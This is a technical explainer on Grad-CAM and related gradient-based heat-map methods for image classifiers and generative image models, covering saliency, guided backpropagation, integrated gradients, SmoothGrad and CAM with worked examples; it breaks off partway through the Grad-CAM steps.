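# Grad-CAM and gradient-based heat maps, from image classifiers to generative image models

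## Convolutional networks, generative models and what a heat map claims

In neural network research, a heat map is a grid of importance values laid over an image, usually coloured from blue for low to red for high. Researchers use these maps to explain why a network gave a particular output for an image. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), one of the best-known methods for making them, marks the regions that raised a network's score for a chosen class. Its inventors designed it mainly for image classifiers, which sort photographs into fixed categories, but others have since tried it on networks that produce images.

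Such maps are wanted largely because a classifier can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A heat map with a red patch on the snow would expose this, while accuracy figures alone would not.

Grad-CAM and related methods compute the gradient of a single number, called the target score. For a classifier, the natural choice is the score for a class such as "dog". A network that generates images has no such score, so the user has to choose a number, and the meaning of the heat map depends on that choice.

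The example here is a photograph from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) that shows both a boxer (a breed of dog) and a tiger cat (a striped cat). The classifier VGG-16 assigned a probability of 0.40 to "boxer" and 0.10 to "tiger cat", and split the rest among its other 998 classes.

### From pixels to class scores

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of learned weights. Its layout is simple, and Selvaraju and colleagues ran many of their experiments on it. The design is old, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) lists its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, as 71.6 percent, compared with 85.8 percent for the best of the twelve networks in the same comparison.

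The input is a 224 by 224 pixel image with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter in VGG-16 has a 3 by 3 window of weights for each channel of its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a grid of values, one per position, called a feature map. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 feature maps, or channels. In the example photograph, one of them might have high values wherever a dark area borders a light one, on both the dog and the cat.

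The network applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each convolution. This function, max(0, t), replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without a nonlinear function between them, the stacked convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Max-pooling layers at five points in the network keep only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width of every feature map. Simonyan and Zisserman doubled the number of channels after each pooling until it reached 512.

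| Stage of VGG-16 | Convolutional layers | Feature maps | Size of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 |
| After the last pooling | none | 512 | 7 × 7 |

Three fully connected layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. Each output of a fully connected layer depends on every input, so it no longer corresponds to a particular position in the picture. The last 1,000 outputs are the class scores, one per category, and can take any value, positive or negative.

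The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z_c is the score for class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. Only differences between scores matter to the result. Since "boxer" came out four times as probable as "tiger cat", its score must have been higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Whether the scores were 12 and 10.61 or 2 and 0.61, the probabilities cannot show.

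### Gradients and backpropagation

Suppose that someone raises one value in the network by 0.01 and the boxer score goes up by 0.03. The ratio, 3, approximates the derivative of the score with respect to that value: the change in one number per small change in another. A gradient is the list of such derivatives for many values at once. Ayyar and colleagues group Grad-CAM with the methods that replace a network by a linear approximation. Near a given picture x₀, the score S behaves roughly like

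S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀),

where w is the gradient at x₀. The approximation holds for small changes. It gives no guarantee about what happens when someone removes the dog altogether.

Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all 150,528 input numbers in one backward pass, whereas measuring them by trial would take an extra run of the network for each number. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the derivative through a sequence of steps is the product of each step's derivative. Selvaraju and colleagues start at the output, put a 1 at the class they want to explain and a 0 at all the others, then work back layer by layer. A ReLU passes the derivative on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, and a max-pooling layer sends it to the position that held the largest value. The pass gives the derivative of the boxer score with respect to every value in every layer.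 A map for "tiger cat" needs a second backward pass that starts with the 1 at that class.

Training the network also uses gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes training as differentiating a measure of error with respect to the filter weights and adjusting the weights accordingly. To explain a classification, gradient-based methods keep the weights fixed and differentiate a class score with respect to pixels or feature maps.

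### Scores before and after the softmax

Even for a classifier, "the score for tiger cat" can mean either the raw score z or the probability p. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the raw score. Lerma and Lucas (2023) relate the two in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The derivative of p_c is p_c(1 − p_c) with respect to its own score and −p_c·p_k with respect to another class's score. For the example photograph, the probability of "tiger cat" changes by 0.09 per unit of the cat score and by −0.04 per unit of the boxer score. Lowering the boxer score therefore makes "tiger cat" more probable, an effect that the gradient of the raw cat score leaves out.

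The difference shows up in the maps. Cai ran Grad-CAM with a later network, ResNet-18, on a picture with the same two animals. With the raw score as target, the map for "tiger cat" also lit up the boxer, and with the probability as target it did not. The algebra explains why. If E_c is the raw-score map for class c, before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, then the probability map equals

p_c · Σ_k p_k (E_c − E_k),

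so each rival class's map gets subtracted, in proportion to that rival's probability. Selvaraju and colleagues show a raw-score map from VGG-16 that covers only the cat, so the spill-over does not happen every time.

Lerma and Lucas raise a more basic objection to raw scores. Adding the same quantity to all 1,000 scores leaves every probability unchanged, even if that quantity varies from picture to picture. Two networks could therefore classify all nearby pictures identically but have very different raw-score gradients and so different heat maps. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but they make an exception for Grad-CAM because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. In an extreme case reported by Cai, ResNet-18 assigned "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal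 while the raw-score map did. Cai proposes differentiating the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability instead.

### Meaning and detail across the layers

A heat map can be computed from any layer, but the choice involves a trade-off. Zeiler and Fergus looked for the image patterns that most strongly activated individual feature maps in an eight-layer classifier. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. A heat map from an early layer would therefore consist of edges shared by the boxer and the cat, while later layers have feature maps that respond to only one of the two animals.

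The later layers lose spatial precision. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which may contain the cat's whole ear. Software stretches the map back to 224 by 224 to lay it over the photograph, and this interpolation produces the smooth blobs. A cell also draws on far more than its own square. Two 3 by 3 convolutions in a row cover 5 by 5 pixels, as Simonyan and Zisserman note, and three cover 7 by 7. After all 13 convolutional layers and the four poolings between them, each cell can depend on a window 196 pixels wide, which is most of the picture, so a red cell on the cat's shoulder does not prove that the evidence lay there.

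Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, since the fully connected layers after it have no grid and localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers. When they used their maps to outline objects, they missed thin bicycles, which they attributed to the maps' coarse 14 by 14 resolution. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had also found that low resolution seemed to hurt localisation, using an earlier kind of map. When they rebuilt the classifier GoogLeNet so that its last maps measured 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, its error in locating objects (counting its five best guesses) fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent. They attributed the original's higher error to its low resolution, though the rebuilt network also had an additional layer and further training.

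### Three claims about one picture

Someone who shows a heat map for "boxer" with a red patch on the dog may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the red area shows where the boxer is. Localisation is the agreement between a heat map and the place where a person marked the object. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the test as whether the evidence centres on a region of interest, which can be defined by a box, an outline or a cell in a grid. The test needs a person's marks but no further run of the network. A method that found the most prominent thing in every photograph would do well on it, and Cai accuses several successors of Grad-CAM of a similar mistake, confusing the ability to locate objects with the ability to explain a decision.

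A heat map is faithful if it agrees with what the network's output depends on. Testing this requires changing the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct breed dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture stayed visible. In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the car produced the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. High values in a feature map therefore do not prove that the output depends on them.

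A heat map can be faithful to the classifier and still fail any localisation test. For the classifier that relied on snow, a faithful map for "wolf" lies on the snow and misses the animal. It is more useful than a map that covers the animal because it shows what the classifier relied on. The result of a faithfulness test also depends on the target score. Covering the cat in the example photograph may hardly move the raw boxer score, but it may well raise the probability of "boxer", because a competing class has dropped out. The change made to the image also has to suit the map's grid. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests class activation maps, on the ground that deleting single pixels does not match such coarse maps.

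The remaining claim is that the method is class-discriminative, meaning that it gives clearly different heat maps for different classes in the same image. In the picture of the dog and the cat, we can test this by changing the target from "boxer" to "tiger cat" and checking whether the red patch moves. Cai adds a harder test with a target that is absent from the picture, the orchid "yellow lady's slipper", which the network rated as the least likely class. If the orchid map still highlights the animals, it has little to do with orchids. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because two maps can differ and both be wrong about the network.

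Selvaraju and colleagues define "class-discriminative" as localising the target category in the image, so the term covers both distinguishing a class from others and locating it. They define faithfulness separately, as the ability to explain accurately the function that the model has learned. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, distinguishes between an explanation's correctness with respect to the model, its coherence with what people already believe, and its contrast with other outcomes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps at least part of this division by scoring faithfulness and localisation with different measures.

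### Networks that produce images

An autoencoder is two networks in a row. The encoder, often convolutional, compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder builds a picture from that code. Training adjusts both so that the output resembles the input, for instance by reducing the sum of squared differences between their pixels. Given the photograph of the dog and the cat, a good autoencoder returns nearly the same photograph. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a range of likely values for each number in the code, and training pushes these ranges towards a standard bell curve. The decoder can then turn random numbers drawn from that curve into a new picture.

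A generative adversarial network also has two parts, but they train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated pictures and scores each as real or generated. Its training rewards correct scores, while the generator's training rewards pictures that the discriminator scores as real. The discriminator is a kind of classifier, and one can differentiate its single score just as in VGG-16. But that score measures how real the picture looks, and the discriminator has no separate scores for dogs or cats.

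A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, software mixes a picture with random noise according to

noisy picture = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) over many steps. A network called the noise predictor receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise in it, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a part of the estimated noise again and again, often for dozens of steps. In text-to-image models the noise predictor also receives the words of a prompt, such as "a dog and a cat on a rug".

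The classic noise predictor is a U-shaped network. Convolutional layers on the descending side shrink the feature maps and add channels, much as in VGG-16. Layers on the ascending side enlarge the maps until the output has the same height and width as the input. Skip connections copy feature maps from the descending side to layers of equal size on the ascending side, so fine detail does not have to pass through the bottom of the U, where the maps are smallest. Many newer image generators use a transformer instead.

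Neither a generator nor a noise predictor outputs a class score. A generator outputs a picture, and a noise predictor outputs a new grid of many thousands of noise values at each step. Grad-CAM can still be applied to such networks mathematically, because any differentiable activation can replace the class score, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out. For a network that writes captions, they used the log probability of the caption. But the researcher has to reduce the output to one number. For an autoencoder, it could be the total reconstruction error or a single number in the latent code. For a diffusion model, it could be the sum of the estimated noise, or the noise at one position, at a step the researcher also has to choose. The researcher could also attach a separate classifier to the finished picture and differentiate its score for "boxer", but the heat map would then depend on the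 classifier as much as on the generator.

These choices limit which of the three claims anyone can make. To test localisation, a person can mark the dog in a picture after it is generated. To test faithfulness, they have to measure against the same number that supplied the gradient. To contrast dog with cat, they need a separate target score for each animal, which a sum over all of the estimated noise cannot provide.

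## Heat maps from pixel gradients, 2013 to 2017

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers proposed several ways of tracing a classifier's output back to individual pixels. Most run a backward pass to the input image, so the map for VGG-16 has 224 by 224 points instead of the 14 by 14 cells of the last feature maps. The methods differ in how they handle the gradient during the backward pass and in how many versions of the image they average over.

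### The plain gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the raw class score with respect to the pixel values. They treated the score as approximately linear near a given photograph, so the gradient gives each pixel value a weight, and they used the size of that weight as its importance. Each pixel has three derivatives (for red, green and blue), and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. If the derivatives of the "boxer" score at one pixel are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the map shows 0.05 there.

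A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the boxer score a lot. The pixel need not have raised the score. The absolute value drops the sign, so a bright spot may mark a place where more light would lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs. They explained that a dark ball on a light background produces negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball".

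Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they entered the method in a 2013 localisation contest. They took the top 5 percent of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30 percent as samples of the background. Because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used a segmentation program to separate the whole object from the background by colour, then drew a box around the largest connected region of object pixels. With five guesses allowed per picture, their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose method was trained on marked object locations. Their result depends on the segmentation step as well as the maps.

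### Three rules at the ReLU

To find the patterns that activate individual feature maps, Zeiler and Fergus started from a high value in one map rather than from a class score. Their deconvolutional network runs the classifier's layers in reverse. At a max-pooling layer, it puts each value back at the position that held the maximum on the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, repeating these steps until it reaches the pixels.

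Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with backpropagation and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation also uses the flipped filters and remembered positions, since they follow from the chain rule. If y is the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R is the derivative arriving from the layer above, backpropagation passes R on where y is positive, while deconvolution passes R on where R is positive, regardless of y. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both to be positive and called the result guided backpropagation.

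| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input y | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Arriving derivative R | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Plain gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one pixel feeds all four units with a weight of 1. Its value in the map is the sum of the row: −0.1 for the plain gradient, 1.3 for deconvolution and 0.5 for guided backpropagation. Brightening this pixel a little would lower the score, yet both modified rules give it a positive value. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither modified rule computes a true gradient. Even when the backward pass starts at the boxer score, the resulting pixel values are not derivatives of that score.

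They made the change because their classifier had no max-pooling layers. Deconvolution therefore had no recorded positions to use, and it failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without pooling. It also blocked negative derivatives, which excluded the units that lower the value under study, and its pictures were much cleaner than those of the other two methods.

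### Covering patches

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus applied with a sliding grey square, needs no derivatives. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups it with methods that treat the network as a black box, since it requires only inputs and outputs. Occlusion also measures the effect of a large change directly, whereas a gradient extrapolates from a tiny one.

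Occlusion requires one run of the network for every position of the patch. A square 32 pixels wide that moves over a 224 by 224 photograph in steps of 8 pixels has 25 positions in each direction, which makes 625 runs. Steps of a single pixel would require 37,249. The plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. The gap narrows a little when someone wants maps for several classes, because each occlusion run yields all 1,000 class scores.

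The results depend on the size and content of the patch, and a later variant fills it with random pixel values instead of grey. If either of the boxer's ears is enough for the network to identify it, covering one at a time hardly lowers the score, and both ears look unimportant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that altering pixels may also lower the score because the network was never trained on such pictures.

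### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to repair a fault of the plain gradient called saturation. They illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a model's output equals its input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 above that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Real classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tested the classifier Inception V4 on a photograph that faded in from black. The score for the correct class climbed early and then flattened out, so a plain gradient at full brightness measures the slope where the score barely changes.

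Integrated gradients collects the derivatives along the whole fade:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here x is the photograph, F is the target score and x′ is the baseline, an input that represents the absence of any object, usually a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the average derivative of F with respect to pixel value i along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in that value. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

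The match is no accident. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always satisfy

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′),

a property called completeness. It gives the map a unit, which the plain gradient lacks. Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability of the winning class as F for their image classifier. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, where VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40, the attributions would add up to about 0.40 if a black image scored close to zero. A region with a total of 0.10 would then account for a quarter of the probability. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, since software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the right value, so a map costs 20 to 300 backward passes.

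Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. A curved path from baseline to photograph would give the same total but different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to inputs with identical roles and values. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition, yet give different shares from the straight line. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. An older method from economics, which raises the inputs one after another in every possible order and averages the results, assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

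*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the plain gradient times the input if the model is nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by any factor of zero or more multiplies the output by the same factor. A ReLU network without added constants is one example. The gradient of such a network is the same all along the fade, so averaging it changes nothing. The saturation example behaves differently only because its formula contains constants.

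### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), a black pixel measured against a black baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the score depends on it. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a more serious case, a skin cancer classifier. Dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, but a black baseline would assign almost no importance to a dark lesion. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained classifiers, so a comparison with it may be irrelevant.

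The usual defence of this behaviour is that the map explains the difference between the photograph and a baseline in which the object is missing, so a pixel that is the same in both gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call for a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. They accept that random noise would qualify as well as a black image, but they found that black may give cleaner edges. The defence holds as long as black represents absence. In the skin images black represents a symptom, so the objection is valid there.

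*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the drawbacks of other baselines. The image furthest from the photograph in pixel values leaves no colour out, but it contains so much information about the photograph that it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. A random image will match the photograph at some pixels by chance, though averaging over many baselines reduces that problem. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) draws the baselines from the dataset, a method called expected gradients, and its maps could highlight black pixels where a black baseline failed to. The attributions then add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the average score over the dataset, instead of the score of a single baseline, and the user still has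 to choose the dataset.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adding a constant to every pixel value can change an integrated-gradients map, depending on the baseline, even when the model's output stays the same. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a published map.

### SmoothGrad

Integrated gradients deals with saturation. Smilkov and colleagues addressed a different problem, the scattered dots that make plain gradient maps hard to read. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually added a little noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives at one pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably along the way. A gradient taken at a single image may therefore depend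 heavily on chance.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph n times and average the resulting maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

M_c is the ordinary gradient map for class c, and each term in the sum uses fresh noise with standard deviation σ. Since an average of derivatives is the derivative of an average, the formula differentiates the boxer score averaged over noisy copies of the photograph, while the plain gradient uses the score of the photograph alone. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

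Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 randomly chosen images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, meaning, for instance, that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. That is close to a test of localisation and is little evidence of faithfulness. They acknowledge that scattered pixels may be central to the network's decisions, in which case smoothing would hide something true. The added noise can also create errors. A black pixel already has the lowest possible value, so half of its noisy copies fall outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62 percent of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples.

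A heat map's appearance also depends on how the researcher draws it. A few extreme derivatives can make the rest of the map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. They also warned about multiplying a map by the photograph, as the formula for integrated gradients does when the baseline is black. The product looks sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph rather than from the gradient.

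Smilkov and colleagues also compared how well the methods separate two objects in the same picture. They scaled the maps for both classes to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of all on many images, but it separated the objects worst, and they left the reason as an open question. (Selvaraju and colleagues had already asked people to name the class from guided backpropagation's pictures.)

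### Why guided backpropagation looks the same for every class

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied an untrained network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. They argue that if the number of filters is large enough, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input picture, whichever class score it starts from. A map explaining this network's output should instead be noise, because the network has learned nothing.

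Take one small patch u of the picture. The ReLU lets through only those filters w whose product with the patch is positive, which means that they resemble it at least slightly. In an average over many such filters, everything they do not share cancels out, and what remains points in the direction of the patch:

average of w over filters with w · u > 0 ∝ u.

The output weights determine whether these copies of the patch add up. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights. The class then affects only which half of the filters remains and how heavily each is weighted, and any large random half gives nearly the same average.

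Nie and colleagues credit Leon Sixt with pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem, so the paper's argument depends more on its experiments. They fed a picture of a tabby cat to a random network with 256 filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient and deconvolution produced noise. Once they added max-pooling, deconvolution produced a cat as well. Pooling keeps the largest value in each block, which is usually positive, and so restores the condition on y that deconvolution leaves out. Small filters matter too, because averaging recovers a few dozen numbers much more easily than a whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a reduced picture less well than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

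In a trained VGG-16 the reconstruction is only partial. It loses most of the background, along with patches that lack edges or other patterns the filters respond to. Nie and colleagues argue that the class does not affect which patches remain, although the cleaned-up picture looks as if it shows the evidence for the class. They show that the weights into two units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution. This is weak support, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but attach them to different inputs. In a more direct experiment, the convolutional layers kept their trained weights and the fully connected layers were given random ones. The guided map hardly changed, even though the fully connected layers compute the class scores. Later randomisation tests apply the same idea to other methods.

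Nie and colleagues also took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, chose two classes at random for each and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They conclude that the plain gradient is sensitive to the class, but the same gap appeared in an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. Large differences between noisy maps are therefore weak evidence for the plain gradient. The small differences between guided maps are much stronger evidence against guided backpropagation, because a map that barely changes between classes cannot explain why the network preferred one to the other.

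In a final experiment, they slightly altered a photograph of a panda. It still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, while guided backpropagation produced almost the same image of a panda for both classifications.

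## From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM, 2015 to 2017

Guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures that barely change with the class. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives coarser maps because it stops at the last convolutional layer, but these maps depend directly on the weights the network has learned for each class. CAM works only for networks that end in a particular way. Grad-CAM uses gradients to extend it to other networks and to scores other than class scores.

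### Global average pooling

CAM requires a network with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with the mean of its values. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed this pooling in *Network In Network* (2013) as a substitute for the fully connected layers at the end of a classifier. Their last layer had one feature map per category, so it had ten maps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The mean of each map was the score for its category, and these scores went straight into the softmax.

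They wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training pictures so closely that it does worse on new ones. Averaging avoids the many weights that a fully connected layer has to learn. On CIFAR-10, their network misclassified 10.41 percent of the test pictures with global average pooling and 11.59 percent with a fully connected layer. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the fully connected version's error to 10.88 percent. In a more conventional network, a fully connected layer with dropout worked slightly better than pooling.

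Lin and colleagues then looked at the ten feature maps. In the map for the correct category, the highest values lay roughly where the object was, although the training data contained category labels but no locations. Their classifier thus produced a rough heat map for every category without further computation.

### Turning a class score into a map

One feature map per class is a severe restriction. Zhou and colleagues put a single linear layer between the pooling and the softmax, so that every feature map can contribute to every class. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in each map, and w_k the learned weight between feature map k and the class in question. The score for that class is

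S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j).

The order of addition does not affect the total, so the sum over feature maps can come first:

S = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ].

The expression in square brackets has one value for each cell, and these values form the class activation map:

M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j).

The mean of the map is the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum without 1/Z, so in their notation the values add up to the score. They also set the constant in the linear layer to zero, having found that it made little or no difference to accuracy.)

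A small example has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The first might respond to dog faces and the second to striped fur. Their means are 1 and 0.5, and their weights for "boxer" are 3 and −1. The dog's face adds 3 to the score and the stripes subtract 0.5, so the score is 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map is [[12, 0], [0, −2]], and its mean is also 2.5.

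A map for another class, such as "tiger cat", needs only a different set of weights and doesn't require a backward pass. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

The method depends on averaging each feature map. An earlier approach to locating objects used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each map. Zhou and colleagues argued that this would locate only one distinctive part of an object. With max pooling, a single strong response to the boxer's muzzle is enough. An average keeps rising as more cells respond to the dog, so training encourages feature maps that cover the whole dog. They trained versions of GoogLeNet with both kinds of pooling. The two versions classified about equally well, with errors of 35.0 and 35.6 percent, but average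 pooling had the lower localisation error, 43.0 percent against 45.3 when each version was allowed five guesses. The difference supports their argument, though it is small and comes from one network.

### The price of a rebuilt network

VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so it has no single weight between a feature map and a class. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and the max-pooling before them. They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million ImageNet images. They rebuilt GoogLeNet and the older classifier AlexNet in a similar way.

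| Network | Error with one guess, original | Rebuilt | Error with five guesses, original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, two convolutional layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual loss in accuracy as 1 to 2 percent. That range fits the error rates with five guesses better than those with one guess, which rose by at least 2.2 percentage points.

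In return they got maps that located objects fairly well. They kept the part of each map above 20 percent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the test pictures of the ImageNet contest, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 42.9 percent with five guesses, compared with 46.4 percent for the plain gradient. A more elaborate choice of boxes reduced GoogLeNet's error to 37.1 percent. An AlexNet and a GoogLeNet trained on marked object locations had errors of 34.2 and 26.7 percent.

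The map describes the rebuilt network, which has different final layers and retrained weights, so it may not show why the original VGG-16 preferred "boxer" to "tiger cat". For anyone who wants an explanation, this is a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy. The added layer also widens the area that each cell can depend on. In the rebuilt VGG-16, that area is a window of 228 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel picture. The map divides the score exactly among the cells, but it does not trace the score back to the pixels under each cell.

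CAM can explain the original GoogLeNet and the ResNet family without any rebuilding, because these networks already end in average pooling and a linear layer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets in the same month that CAM appeared. ResNets add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Their last feature maps measure 7 by 7 cells.

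Zhou and colleagues also changed what the score measured by keeping the convolutional layers of their rebuilt GoogLeNet and training a new linear classifier on the pooled values. In one case, they trained it to distinguish 350 street photographs containing text from outdoor scenes. The score then measured whether an image contained text, which was not one of the network's original categories, and the resulting maps highlighted the lettering. The new score still had to be a weighted sum of the pooled values.

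### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps for networks with any number of layers between the feature maps and the output. Such networks have no learned weight w_k for CAM to use, so Grad-CAM computes a substitute from the gradient in six steps.

The user first chooses a target score y, such as the raw score for "boxer", and a convolutional layer, usually the last. One forward pass gives that layer's feature maps A_k, with the ReLU already applied, so none of their values are negative.

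A backward pass from y to the chosen layer then gives the derivative ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) for every cell of every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps of 196 cells each, so the pass gives 100,352 derivatives.

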